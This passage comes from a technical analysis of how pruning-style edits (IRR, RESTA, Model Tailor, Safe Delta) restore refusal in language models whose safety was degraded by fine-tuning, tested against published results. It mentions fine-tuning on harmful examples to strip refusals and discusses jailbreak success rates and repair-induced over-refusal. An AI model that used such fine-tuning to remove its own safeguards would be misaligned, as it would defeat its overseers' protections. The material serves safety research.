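| Mixture with extra code | 39.0 | 58.1 | 14.7 | 59.8 |

SparseGPT preserved general ability much better with either dataset, but it preserved coding only when the calibration data included plenty of code. The two methods also delete different weights, so compensation may not explain the whole difference. When repairing a fine-tuned model, compensation could also recover its harmful compliance.

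One could test the prediction directly by multiplying c by a factor t and raising t from 0 to 1. On the input (1, 0.9), the change in output is −1 + 0.81t, so the repair should weaken steadily. If harmful requests shared the task data's correlations and the probability of refusal still didn't fall as t rose, that would count against Prediction 2. The probability of refusal is a better measure than the refusal rate, which can stay flat until many answers flip at once.

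### Prediction 3: abilities missing from the calibration data are unprotected

Let G be the layer's Hessian on the inputs for some other ability, such as legal reasoning in a model fine-tuned on mathematics. The edit adds an error of ½ δᵀGδ to the layer's output on those inputs. The method minimises ½ δᵀHδ and never uses G, so it protects the other ability only to the extent that that ability's inputs resemble the calibration data. A task score measures performance on data similar to the calibration data, so it can stay high while the other ability disappears.

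Compensation can make the loss of another ability much worse. If the two inputs in the two-weight example keep their correlation of 0.9, but the second is ten times weaker on the calibration data, then H = [[1, 0.09],[0.09, 0.01]], and deleting Δ_1 = 1 gives c = 0.09/0.01 = 9. The second weight has to move this far because its input is so weak. The task loss rises by only 0.095, but if another ability produces the input (0, 1), the output changes by 9. SparseGPT's standard damping reduces this to about 6.

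Deletion without compensation is safer because every weight has a value it had in either the aligned or the fine-tuned model. The combination may still work badly, but the edit moves the weights towards those of the aligned model, which is known to work. Pruning instead sets weights to zero, so pruning studies probably overstate the losses from deleting updates. They are more informative about compensation, which moves weights to values that neither model had.

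#### Evidence from changing the calibration data

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Brain Surgeon*, used Wanda to delete half the weights of BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual model. When they used 256 English passages as calibration data, perplexity rose by 15% in English and by 758% in Gujarati. They then drew the passages from 20 languages, in proportion to each language's share of the model's training data. Only one passage was in Gujarati, though others were in related languages such as Hindi and Marathi. Gujarati perplexity rose by only 43% with this mixture, and English perplexity rose no more than it had with the English passages alone.

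The average task score barely showed the difference. It was 55.4% with English calibration and 55.5% with the mixture, compared with 57.6% before pruning. None of the tasks was in Gujarati.

Results from a smaller model, BLOOM-560m, show that compensation can add to the damage. With English calibration, SparseGPT's perplexity was slightly better than Wanda's in English (32 against 34), but far worse in Swahili (6,011 against 919) and Indonesian (about 76,000 against 109). Zeng and colleagues suggest that a Hessian biased towards English led SparseGPT to adjust the remaining weights in the wrong direction. The example with c = 9 shows how that could happen. But compensation does not always hurt abilities outside the calibration data. In the larger model, SparseGPT did better than Wanda in Gujarati even with English calibration.

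Pruning can also reduce accuracy more on specialist tests than on general ones. In *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains*, Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2025) deleted half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. When they used SparseGPT with general text as calibration data, the model kept 72.9% of its accuracy on legal tests. It kept 88.6% with their method, which combines activations from legal and general text. Accuracy on general tests was nearly the same for both methods, at 92.2% and 92.6% of the original, so those tests alone would not have revealed the legal losses.

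The new method also changes how activations are combined, but most of its gain seems to come from the data. Averaged over several models, adding legal text to ordinary SparseGPT lowered perplexity on legislation from 7.2 to 6.7, and the new way of combining activations lowered it no further.

Xu and colleagues report the largest hidden loss. Across four calibration sets, LLaMA-3.1-8B's average scores on two commonsense tests were within 2.85 points of each other, but the share of coding ability it retained ranged from 0.4% to 52.3%.

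#### Evidence that complicates the prediction

Some abilities survive pruning without calibration data of their own. When Zeng and colleagues calibrated on Igbo alone, perplexity rose by 29% in English and 31% in Igbo. BLOOM was trained on far more English than Igbo, which seems to make its English more robust. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) likewise found that scores on semantic similarity tests varied little with the calibration data. However, one model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews was 74% with Wikipedia text and about 60% with other datasets.

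Matching the calibration data to a task doesn't always help that task, as Williams and colleagues note in discussing *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024). "Unprotected" therefore means that an ability is at risk, and some unprotected abilities will survive undamaged.

Average accuracy can also hide losses when a pruning method uses no calibration data. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, removed the smallest weights from networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. At 50% pruning, overall accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted significantly relative to the average. Their 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the effect is real but involves fewer than 170 classes. At 90% pruning, 637 classes shifted significantly.

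Hidden capability losses also occur when developers restore refusal by retraining. Guo and colleagues used 50 safety examples to repair models fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless ones. MMLU scores rose slightly in two of the repaired models, but their accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 10.6 and 13.0 points.

A fair test of Prediction 3 would run the same repair twice, using calibration sets that cover different abilities, and measure all of those abilities after each run. If the same abilities declined equally in both runs, the calibration data would not determine the losses, and the prediction would fail. It would also fail if the task score reliably fell whenever an untested ability declined.

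### Prediction 4: single scores mislead when many updates go together

When a method deletes the set U without compensation, the change in safety loss is approximately

Σ_i (−g_iΔ_i + ½ K_iiΔ_i²) + Σ_{i<j} K_ijΔ_iΔ_j,

with both sums running over U. A score computed one update at a time can include everything in the first sum and nothing in the second. For 1,000 deleted updates, the first sum has 1,000 terms and the second has 499,500.

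Fine-tuning tends to give the pair terms the same sign, whereas terms with random signs would mostly cancel. A gradient step changes each weight in a row of a matrix in proportion to that weight's input. On the example that produced the step, each change contributes in proportion to the square of its input, so all the contributions move the output in the same direction. Training on many different examples weakens this pattern but probably doesn't remove it, and LoRA makes the entries of the update even more dependent on each other.

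Scoring updates separately and adding the scores can give far too low an estimate of the error from deleting them all. Suppose 1,000 updates each add 0.001 to the same output. Deleting all of them changes the output by 1, for a squared error of 1. Deleting only one gives a squared error of 0.000001, so the 1,000 separate scores add up to 0.001, which is too low by a factor of 1,000.

Singh and Alistarh found that keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian can be surprisingly inaccurate in image networks. The comparison of L-OBS with ExactOBS on BERT also suggests that this approximation can be inaccurate.

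Scores can rank updates usefully even when their total is wrong. If every score is too low by the same factor, the order of deletion doesn't change. Wanda nearly ties with SparseGPT at 50% deletion, which shows that scoring weights individually can be good enough for choosing which ones to delete. Prediction 4 is therefore more reliable about the size of the effect than about which updates a method should choose.

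One could check this prediction by deleting updates in batches and comparing the summed scores with the measured change in safety loss. The prediction fails if the two stay close even after many correlated deletions. If recomputing the scores after every batch never leads to a better choice of updates to delete, the original scores are adequate in practice, whatever their errors.

### Prediction 5: a fixed deletion works only if the harmful change is concentrated

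Return to the simple case where the aligned model sits at a minimum and K is constant. After the method deletes U, the remaining damage to the safety loss is

½ Δ_RᵀK_RRΔ_R.

Refusal returns if the damage left after deletion is small enough. If 1% of the updates cause all the damage, deleting that 1% removes all of it. If all the updates contribute equally and reinforce one another on a single output, deleting a share p leaves (1 − p)² of the damage. Deleting 10% then leaves 81% and deleting half leaves 25%, regardless of which updates are deleted.

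There is therefore no reason to expect one fixed deletion percentage to suit every fine-tune. Even when two fine-tunes have the same spread, the longer run may leave more damage to remove.

Several results suggest that safety is concentrated in some sense. In Guo and colleagues' baseline model, the sharpest direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the safety curvature they measured, compared with 27% of the curvature for a test of science questions. Springer and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate.

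But a single direction in weight space can involve every weight equally. The evenly spread example above has one harmful direction, and deleting 10% of its entries leaves 81% of the damage. These findings favour methods that delete directions over methods that delete individual entries. They also describe the directions in which the model is sensitive, but an update may not be large in those directions.

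Guo and colleagues also tried to locate the damage by copying activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the activation after the final layer restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusing over complying, measured at the first word of the answer. This is only weak evidence that the final layer's own weights are responsible, because the activation at that point already contains the results of all the earlier layers, and the model does almost no further computation before picking its first word.

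Prediction 5 is close to circular if the only evidence of concentration is that the deletion worked. An independent check is to add only Δ_U to the aligned model, which should reproduce most of the damage if the harmful change is concentrated in U. The prediction would lose support if a small deletion restored refusal across many fine-tunes but adding the same updates by themselves to the aligned model did almost nothing.

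### How large updates strain the approximation

A quadratic approximation works where the curvature stays roughly constant, and for pruning that region can be fairly large. Singh and Alistarh found that predicted losses matched actual losses well as they pruned each of three layers of a small image network to half its weights. However, the network had finished training on that loss, and they changed only one layer at a time.

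For the safety loss, fine-tuning seems to leave such a region quickly. Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature at θ0 is a valid guide only extremely close to θ0, because the sharp directions change in strength and orientation during training. Guo and colleagues found that the sharpest safety curvature of one matrix in the final layer increased 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while curvature in the middle layers fell.

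Part of that increase probably comes from a steeper slope, because the curvature estimate uses squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, and those gradients grow when the model stops refusing. The measurement therefore supports Prediction 1 but makes it harder to tell how much K itself changed.

If the curvature rose steadily from 1 to 11.2 along a path of length 1 from θ0 to θ1, the safety loss would rise by 2.2. The quadratic formula at θ0 predicts a rise of 0.5. The formula at θ1, with its slope term, predicts that deleting the whole update would lower the loss by 0.5. Deletion would actually lower the loss by 2.2, so the formula gets the direction right but underestimates the size by a factor of more than four.

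Scaling down an update gives another rough check. If the safety loss were quadratic around θ0, half the update would cause 25% of the damage and a quarter would cause about 6%. In the Korean results from Nikkumbh and colleagues, half the update caused 39% of the rise in flagged answers and a quarter caused 27%. These figures may be higher than predicted because the aligned model was not at a minimum, or because the number of flagged answers does not rise in proportion to the loss.

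Springer and colleagues tested whether a version of ΔᵀFΔ could predict which fine-tunes would damage safety, using two small models and seven datasets. It separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones after full fine-tuning, but showed no clear relationship to damage after LoRA. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make curvature measured before fine-tuning a poor predictor. Predictions about the amount of damage are therefore less reliable for LoRA, even though its updates have a simpler structure.

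The output formula behind Prediction 2 doesn't have this problem, because a linear layer's output is exactly linear in its weights. The changes of −0.19, −1 and −1.81 hold for an update of any size as long as the layer's input stays the same. But edits to earlier layers will change that input, and the relationship between one layer's output and refusal is far from linear. A change of −0.19 might restore refusal in a model that had barely lost it, and a change of −1 might be too little after a long fine-tune.

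## IRR: deleting conflicting updates and compensating on task data

Identify, Remove and Recalibrate (IRR) is the most direct use of Optimal Brain Surgeon for repairing safety. Wu and colleagues proposed it in the same paper that defined deletion with a mask. The method finds updates that conflict with safety, returns those weights to their values in the aligned model, and adjusts the weights it keeps so that the model stays good at its fine-tuning task. The repaired weights are

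θ0 + (1 − m) ⊙ (Δ + c),

where m marks the deleted updates and c is the compensation. Safety data determine m, but only task data determine c. This is the arrangement that Prediction 2 warns about.

### How IRR chooses the updates

IRR starts from a safety vector, which has one number for every weight and points from an unsafe version of the model towards a safe one. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, explain how to build one for their own repair method, RESTA. Subtracting the model as it was before safety training from the aligned model would seem the natural choice, but alignment training also teaches helpfulness, so the difference would mix the two. They instead trained the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, which removes refusal and leaves most other behaviour alone. The safety vector is then

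s = θ0 − θ_unsafe.

IRR compares the sign of each update with the sign of the same entry in s. Suppose s is +0.004 for some weight. If fine-tuning moved that weight by −0.003, the update conflicts with safety and becomes a candidate for deletion. IRR would keep an update of +0.003, which agrees with safety.

The sign test gives the direction that Prediction 1 requires. To first order, deleting update i changes the safety loss by −g_iΔ_i. If moving a weight along the safety vector lowers the safety loss, then g_i and s_i have opposite signs, so deleting a conflicting update lowers the loss and deleting an agreeing one raises it. However, the safety vector is only a proxy for the slope. It measures how far training moved each weight between two other models, and the slope at θ1 may point in a different direction, particularly after a long fine-tune.

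Selecting updates by direction can have a very large effect. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, split a model's updates into two groups, multiplied one group by a factor k and rescaled the other to balance it. They tried six values of k between 0.5 and 1.5 and measured accuracy on GSM8K. With a random split, accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%. Splitting by the sign of the update also made little difference. But when they split by the sign of the update times its gradient, accuracy was zero for four of the six values and at most 27% for the other two. In this split the slope terms all push the loss the same way instead of mostly cancelling, as they do in a random split.

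In the same experiment, the first-order formula predicts a lower loss for k above 1, but accuracy still collapsed, to 0.15% at k = 1.1. A slope can therefore identify a set of updates with a very large joint effect but predict the wrong sign for that effect when the edit is large. Tang and colleagues edited everything that post-training had changed in the model. One user's fine-tune usually changes much less, so IRR may stay in the range where the slope is reliable.

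The sign of one update probably means little by itself. In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the same group could substantially alter individual values and even signs while the model kept its performance. If the sign test works, it is because small effects add up over very many weights.

IRR then ranks the updates by Fisher information, computed on harmful questions paired with safe answers. For each weight, this is the average squared gradient of log p(safe answer | harmful question), so a high value means that a small change in the weight would considerably change the probability of a safe answer. Squaring removes the gradient's sign, so the ranking does not distinguish helpful updates from harmful ones. IRR uses the sign test for that.

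IRR deletes the highest-ranked updates first, the reverse of the classical order, until it reaches a preset share. Wu and colleagues set this share at 60%, 10% and 80% for their three tasks. The ranking leaves out the pair terms of Prediction 4, though IRR needs only the order of the scores.

### Where the compensation comes from

The compensation formula first appeared in *Model Tailor* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which addressed a different problem. Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, often lose old abilities when users fine-tune them on a new task. To reduce this loss, Zhu, Sun and colleagues sought to delete about 90% of the fine-tuning updates while preserving as much performance on the new task as possible. As in SparseGPT, they keep each layer's outputs close to their values before the deletion, in this case on the new task's inputs. They also limit the total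 distance between the repaired weights and the weights before fine-tuning. Limiting the loss of old abilities directly would be better, but the data for the old tasks are often unavailable.

The derivation then simplifies the problem by dropping the limit on total distance and requiring one chosen weight to return exactly to its old value. The result is Hassibi and Stork's compensation and saliency, with the update in place of the weight. One statement of the theorem leaves out the factor ½ in the saliency, though the proof includes it, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

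Without the limit on total distance, compensation can move the kept weights further from their old values. Zhu and colleagues plotted the weights before and after compensation and found that it did. They describe the effect as moving the model closer to its fine-tuned state. This is true of the layer's output on task data, but it can't be literally true of each kept weight, which already has its fine-tuned value before compensation begins. Zhu and colleagues use the formula to bring the output closer to the fine-tuned model's, but doing so is dangerous in a safety repair.

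IRR uses Model Tailor's compensation step but selects updates differently. Model Tailor keeps the updates that score highest on a mixture of size and Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency, both of which concern the new task. IRR uses safety data to choose which updates to delete, then adjusts the remaining ones using a Hessian computed from 1,000 task examples.

Model Tailor's results offer an early check on Prediction 2, though they concern lost abilities rather than lost refusal. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned InstructBLIP, a model that describes images and answers questions about them, on Flickr30k, a captioning dataset. The table gives scores before and after compensation. Caption scores can exceed 100.

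| Model | Average on eight old tasks | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.1 | 101.8 |
| 90% of updates deleted | 90.75 | 93.21 |
| The same, with compensation | 92.94 | 94.40 |

Performance on the old tasks improved after compensation, but it should have fallen from 90.75 towards 84.1 if compensation had restored the deleted behaviour. Half of the old tasks are also captioning tasks, so their inputs should resemble the calibration data, and under Prediction 2 harm should be greatest on such inputs.

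This result counts against a simple version of the prediction. The most likely explanation is that deleting 90% of a layer's updates somewhat garbles its outputs, and compensation corrects them for every task. Compensation would then have two effects: repairing the damage done by the deletion and restoring what the deletion was meant to remove. The first effect seems to have been larger here, but it may not be in a safety repair, where the first few words of an answer can determine whether the model refuses.

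### Results on Llama-2-7B-chat

Wu and colleagues tested IRR on Llama-2-7B-chat, now an old model, after fine-tuning it on maths, code or Chinese. They measured safety on plain harmful questions and on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past the model's refusals.

On the maths task, IRR raised the safety score from 80.12 to 99.56 on harmful questions and from 35.25 to 79.65 on jailbreaks. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.06% to 42.91%, a difference of two questions out of 1,319. Wu and colleagues also report large safety gains with task performance maintained for code and Chinese, and they found the same pattern with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

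These are strong results for a method that does no retraining after the fine-tune. About a fifth of the jailbreak attacks still succeed, though some of those would probably have worked on the aligned model too.

The paper's figures for Safe LoRA, a method that projects updates onto a safety subspace, are identical for maths and for Chinese. Two different fine-tunes are unlikely to agree to the last decimal on every measure, so one set is presumably a copying error, and the Chinese figures for Safe LoRA are unusable.

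The shares of 60%, 10% and 80% fit Prediction 5. The three fine-tunes started from the same model and went through the same repair, yet the share deleted varied by a factor of eight. Someone repairing a fourth fine-tune would have no formula for the right share and would need to try several, running a safety test and a task test on each. But the shares are weak evidence about where the harmful change is, because a low share might mean either that the change is concentrated or that more deletion would hurt task performance too much.

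### Adding the safety vector instead

RESTA, one of the baselines for IRR, uses the safety vector more simply. It deletes nothing and adds a multiple of s to all the weights:

repaired weights = θ1 + γs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues justify this by treating the update as the sum of an ideal task change and an unwanted step of −λs. Adding γs reduces the unwanted step to −(λ − γ)s, which is zero if γ equals λ, but λ is unknown and presumably differs between fine-tunes. They used γ = 0.5 throughout.

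The IRR paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on five datasets, including maths, code and Chinese, and tested it on 550 harmful questions with GPT-4 as the judge. Before fine-tuning, the aligned model answered 2.18% of the questions unsafely. The table gives the results for full fine-tuning and includes a column for DARE, which here deleted 30% of the updates at random and rescaled the rest.

| Fine-tuned on | Unsafe answers (%) | With DARE | With RESTA | Task score before and after RESTA |
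|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 12.91 | 13.66 | 1.82 | 31.39, 31.84 |
| Code | 26.98 | 25.90 | 3.85 | 18.29, 17.68 |
| Chinese | 28.87 | 28.88 | 7.09 | 65.8, 65.8 |
| English | 33.98 | 36.91 | 9.38 | 90, 90 |
| Hindi | 8.04 | 4.73 | 1.27 | 43.17, 42.97 |

RESTA removed most of the damage while barely reducing task performance. It worked less well after LoRA, where it cut the average share of unsafe answers from 33.57% to 13.22%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from the same set of 550 used for testing. But on a separate set of 196 harmful questions, RESTA cut unsafe answers from 13.4% to 1.54% for code and from 12.37% to 1.54% for Chinese, so the vector also works on questions outside the original set.

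RESTA and IRR make different errors. RESTA changes every weight along s, including weights that fine-tuning didn't change and weights whose updates were already consistent with safety. Like compensation, this can produce values that neither the aligned nor the fine-tuned model had. IRR uses only the signs of s, so errors in the size of its entries don't affect the result.

IRR also needs task examples and a suitable share of the updates to delete for each fine-tune. RESTA needs one vector per aligned model, which a provider can reuse for every customer. *TRACE* also uses a reusable vector but learns a better one in advance, so the provider can repair a fine-tune without seeing the user's data.

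### Random deletion as a test of Prediction 2

DARE is useful here because it compensates without any calibration data. *Language Models are Super Mario* proves that the rescaling keeps the expected output of a linear layer unchanged. The proof makes no assumption about the input, so the rescaling preserves how fine-tuning changed the model's responses to harmful requests as well as to maths problems. Tang and colleagues (2024) similarly find that the loss stays approximately unchanged on any dataset.

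The actual change can differ from its expected value, but not by much when many updates contribute. For example, suppose 1,000 updates each add 0.001 to an output, for a total of 1. After DARE deletes 90% of them and multiplies the rest by ten, the total is still 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Without rescaling, the average would be 0.1.

This would explain why DARE left the safety score of Wu and colleagues' maths model flat at about 80. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found little change with DARE. Unsafe answers went from 22.16% to 22.02% on average across the five fully fine-tuned models. The clearest exception was the Hindi model trained with LoRA, where DARE cut unsafe answers from 21.16% to 8.97%.

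So deletion followed by a compensation that preserves the update's overall effect also preserves the damage, as Prediction 2 implies. But this is an easy test to pass, because DARE's rescaling restores the old output on all inputs. IRR's compensation is fitted to task data, so it restores the output on harmful requests only if they share the task's correlations. The comparison also lacks a safety score for random deletion without rescaling, which changes the model far more. *Language Models are Super Mario* compared each layer's activations before and after deleting half the updates of a 7-billion-weight maths model. Their similarity fell to about 0.85 without rescaling and stayed above 0.95 with it. If safety rose without rescaling and fell back with it, the case for Prediction 2 would be much stronger.

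The safety score hardly changes under random deletion, which also suggests that the damage is spread over many updates, each with a small effect. If one update carried all of it, DARE at 90% would have a 90% chance of removing the damage completely and a 10% chance of multiplying it by ten. Either outcome would noticeably change the score. IRR's success is compatible with spread-out damage, since the sign test can pick out many small conflicting updates.

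Uniform rescaling would not work for IRR, because IRR's deletions are not random. *Language Models are Super Mario* deleted the smallest 70% of updates and rescaled the rest. On 7-billion-weight models, GSM8K accuracy was 46.70% without the rescaling and 0.37% with it. The remaining updates were the largest and already accounted for most of the effect, so scaling them up made the total change too large. When updates are selected deliberately, the compensation has to depend on which ones were deleted, and it can be calculated using the Hessian.

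DARE's stability depends on updates being small, typically below 0.002. In the same study, many of a coding model's updates exceeded 0.01 when measured from a more distant ancestor, and deleting only 10% of the updates cut accuracy on a programming test from 63.41% to zero. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) also found that the method works poorly with large updates and high deletion rates. The flat safety scores therefore apply to ordinary fine-tunes and might not hold after heavy further training.

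### Does more calibration data bring harm back?

Varying the number of task examples used to compute IRR's Hessian gives a closer test of Prediction 2. With only a few examples, the Hessian contains little information about how the task's activations vary together. Most weight matrices in Llama-2-7B take 4,096 inputs, but eight maths problems of 200 tokens each would supply 1,600 activation vectors, and the compensation can move weights only in the directions those vectors span. A thousand problems would cover far more directions. If harmful requests share some of the task's correlations, a better-fitted compensation should restore more of the harmful behaviour.

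The results lean that way:

| Task examples | Average jailbreak safety, full fine-tuning | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.52 | 81.60 |
| 1,000 | 82.45 | 80.29 |

Task accuracy did not improve in return. Taken at face value, the extra 992 examples bought a slightly less safe model and nothing else.

However, the drops are only 3.07 and 1.31 points, and Wu and colleagues give no error bars. They read the results as showing no significant effect of the number of examples. The DARE column in the RESTA experiments gives a rough idea of the noise in such scores. Random deletion with rescaling should leave safety about where it was, yet unsafe answers rose by 2.93 points in the English model and fell by 3.31 in the Hindi one. Those experiments used different questions and a different safety scale, but they suggest that a three-point shift is unremarkable. Full fine-tuning and LoRA moved in the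 same direction, but this adds only a little evidence of a real effect, because two random changes would agree in direction half the time.

Wu and colleagues also ran IRR without compensation, which is a more direct test, and the results changed only slightly. Any harm that compensation brings back must therefore be small next to the 44 points of jailbreak safety that IRR gained on the maths task. The result also leaves open whether compensation is needed at all.

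The effect may be this small because harmful requests produce different correlations from maths problems, in which case the compensation would have little effect on them. Or the compensation may have had little to correct. DARE shows that a task can survive heavy deletion with only a simple rescaling, so IRR's deletions may have disturbed the task very little. A small disturbance needs only a small c, which cannot restore much of anything. Measuring the size of c, and how much it changes each layer's output on harmful requests, would distinguish the two explanations.

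If the second is right, IRR has not yet properly tested Prediction 2. A proper test would need a fine-tune where deletion badly hurts task performance and compensation recovers most of the loss.

### Model Tailor on a safety-trained model

Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Model Tailor as a safety repair in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*. They gave safety training to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that can process images, and then fine-tuned it on six image tasks in turn. The model failed to respond safely to 2.86% of harmful inputs before the six tasks and 42.56% after them. With Model Tailor, the rate after the six tasks was 28.29%.

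Model Tailor thus undid about 36% of the damage. It undid 32% when Wang and colleagues mixed 0.1% of harmful examples into the training data, and between 21% and 42% when they changed the order of the tasks. These improvements are small for a method that normally deletes nine in ten updates.

Model Tailor's selection of updates is at least as plausible an explanation for the model remaining unsafe as its compensation. It keeps the updates that matter most for the new task and uses no safety data. If those updates also cause most of the harm, the model stays unsafe whether or not anything compensates for the deleted ones. Wang and colleagues did not run Model Tailor without its compensation, so their results cannot separate the effects of selection and compensation.

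Other results suggest that choosing the right updates mattered far more than deleting many of them. One version of IRR uses safety data to select 5% to 15% of the columns in each matrix, returns them to their earlier values and adjusts nothing else. In the runs with harmful examples, it cut unsafe responses from 58.22% to 6.02%, compared with 40.52% for Model Tailor.

Wang and colleagues also found that the weights most important for safety overlap substantially with those most important for the task. Deleting updates to the shared weights should reduce task performance, leaving a loss for the compensation to recover. A fine-tune with this overlap would therefore be a stricter test of Prediction 2 than the maths model was.

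### Over-refusal and untested abilities

Wu and colleagues measured safety and performance on the fine-tuning task, but not over-refusal. IRR could cause over-refusal because its sign test removes updates that oppose the safety vector and keeps those that agree with it. Suppose the aligned model is at 0 on some internal signal that favours refusal, and two fine-tuning updates contribute −3 and +2, which puts the fine-tuned model at −1. Deleting the −3 update puts the repaired model at +2, which makes it more inclined to refuse than the aligned model was.

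Neither returning to θ0 nor shrinking the whole update could overshoot in this way. How often overshooting happens in practice is unknown. Real updates interact, and many that agree with s will do so by chance and have no effect on refusal. Still, a safety score of 99.56 cannot distinguish a model that has regained its original refusal behaviour from one that now refuses anything that sounds dangerous.

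The other gap in the evidence is abilities outside the task. GSM8K covers the same kind of problem as the maths model's calibration data, so by Prediction 3 it is the score least likely to reveal a hidden capability loss. Compensation is riskier than deletion here, although its small effect on the measured scores suggests that it may not have changed the weights much.

Model Tailor's results on LLaVA-1.5 show that other abilities can recover unevenly. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Flickr30k, deleted 90% of the updates and compensated on the new task.

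| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired with Model Tailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (new task) | 3.5 | 77.1 | 75.4 |
| Science questions | 66.8 | 63.86 | 67.15 |
| Photographs taken by blind users | 50.0 | 27.24 | 42.28 |
| Reading text in images | 58.27 | 40.03 | 43.89 |
| Average of all nine tests | 58.62 | 56.42 | 61.87 |

Performance on science questions recovered fully, but performance on reading text in images regained only about a fifth of what it had lost and stayed 14 points below the original model's. The average of all nine tests is still higher for the repaired model than for the original, because the score on the new task rose by 72 points. It is unclear whether the compensation or the kept updates caused the remaining loss, since Zhu and colleagues do not give separate scores for each test without compensation.

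Running IRR's maths model on a programming test and on XSTest's safe prompts would supply the missing checks and take a few hours at most. GSM8K cannot replace either check, because a model can solve school maths problems well and still refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process.

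## Safe Delta and related methods: measuring curvature on safety data

IRR computes its compensation from task data, so that step does nothing to protect refusal. A repair can instead estimate how much an edit reduces safety and keep that reduction within a limit. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Safe Delta*, which is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. These companies don't know beforehand whether a dataset is harmful, how large it is or what task it covers, so one repair has to suit very different fine-tunes.

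### How Safe Delta decides what to keep

Safe Delta first estimates how much the fine-tuning updates degrade safety. It then selects which updates to keep, aiming to maximize task performance while keeping the total safety loss under a limit. Finally, it adds a "safety compensation vector" to reduce the remaining safety loss.

The second step is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a traveller packs the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. Let b_i be the benefit of keeping update i and s_i its estimated safety cost. The method looks for a set R of kept updates that maximises

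Σ b_i over R, subject to Σ s_i over R ≤ L.

A simple approximate solution keeps the updates with the highest b_i/s_i first and stops at the limit L.

Classical pruning theory suggests a form for the cost. Write K0 for the Hessian of the safety loss at the aligned model θ0. If θ0 is a minimum of that loss, keeping update i alone costs

s_i = ½ (K0)_ii Δ_i².

If the benefit also grows with Δ_i², the update's size cancels out of the ratio. The method then keeps updates in order of their weights' safety curvature, lowest first, and the sizes affect only how soon the total reaches L.

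A limit L on loss adapts better than IRR's preset share of deletions, because a fine-tune with more estimated damage has more of its updates deleted, as Prediction 5 requires. Someone still has to choose L, and how well the limit works depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Adding up each update's estimated loss separately leaves out the pair terms of Prediction 4, so the true loss can far exceed L when the kept updates reinforce one another.

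Even an accurate total could miss failures on individual prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a model can meet a limit on its average safety loss while getting much worse on some prompts. If the loss rises by 1 on five prompts out of 100 and stays the same on the rest, the average rises by only 0.05. The paper proposes limiting the rise on most prompts individually.

### Compensation that protects refusal

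The compensation in Safe Delta has the opposite aim to the one that Wu and colleagues use in IRR, and the classical formula can serve either. Seen from θ0, the kept updates Δ_R disturb the aligned model, and the weights in U are free to offset that disturbance. The change to U that minimises the safety loss is

c = −(K0_UU)⁻¹ K0_UR Δ_R.

In the earlier two-weight example, let the off-diagonal entry of K0 be 0.9. If the method keeps Δ_1 = 1 and returns the second weight to its aligned value, the safety cost is 0.5. Compensation then moves the second weight by −0.9 and reduces the cost to 0.095.

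But on a task input of (1, 0.9), the kept update used to raise the output by 1, and now the output rises by only 0.19. This reverses the roles in Prediction 2. Compensation fitted to safety data undoes what the model learned, to the extent that task inputs produce the same correlations as harmful requests. This failure is easier to catch than the one in Prediction 2, because customers usually test the skill they paid for and rarely test refusal.

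Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta consistently preserved safety on four diverse datasets and didn't affect the gains from harmless datasets. If so, either the two kinds of input produce different correlations or the compensation was small. Neither explanation covers abilities outside both datasets. Under Prediction 3, those abilities are unprotected, and so is the model's willingness to answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

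### Safe Delta on purely harmful and mixed data

*TRACE*, which proposes a rival method, tests Safe Delta on Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B after full fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuning datasets contained only harmful examples, while others combined 500 harmful examples with an ordinary task. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests. OneShot, a baseline, retrains the damaged model on a single safety example.

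| Fine-tuning data | Llama, no repair | Safe Delta | OneShot | Qwen, no repair | Safe Delta | OneShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 18 | 18 | 100 | 3 | 44 | 36 |
| 500 harmful | 10 | 12 | 67 | 5 | 15 | 53 |
| 1,000 harmful | 11 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Dialogue summaries + 500 harmful | 11 | 98 | 47 | 2 | 100 | 24 |
| Database queries + 500 harmful | 20 | 98 | 35 | 4 | 100 | 7 |
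| Maths + 500 harmful | 12 | 98 | 33 | 1 | 100 | 40 |

Safe Delta barely helped the Llama model trained on 500 harmful examples alone, but it almost completely repaired the models trained on the same 500 examples plus task data. Adding task data shouldn't make the harmful part of the update easier to find.

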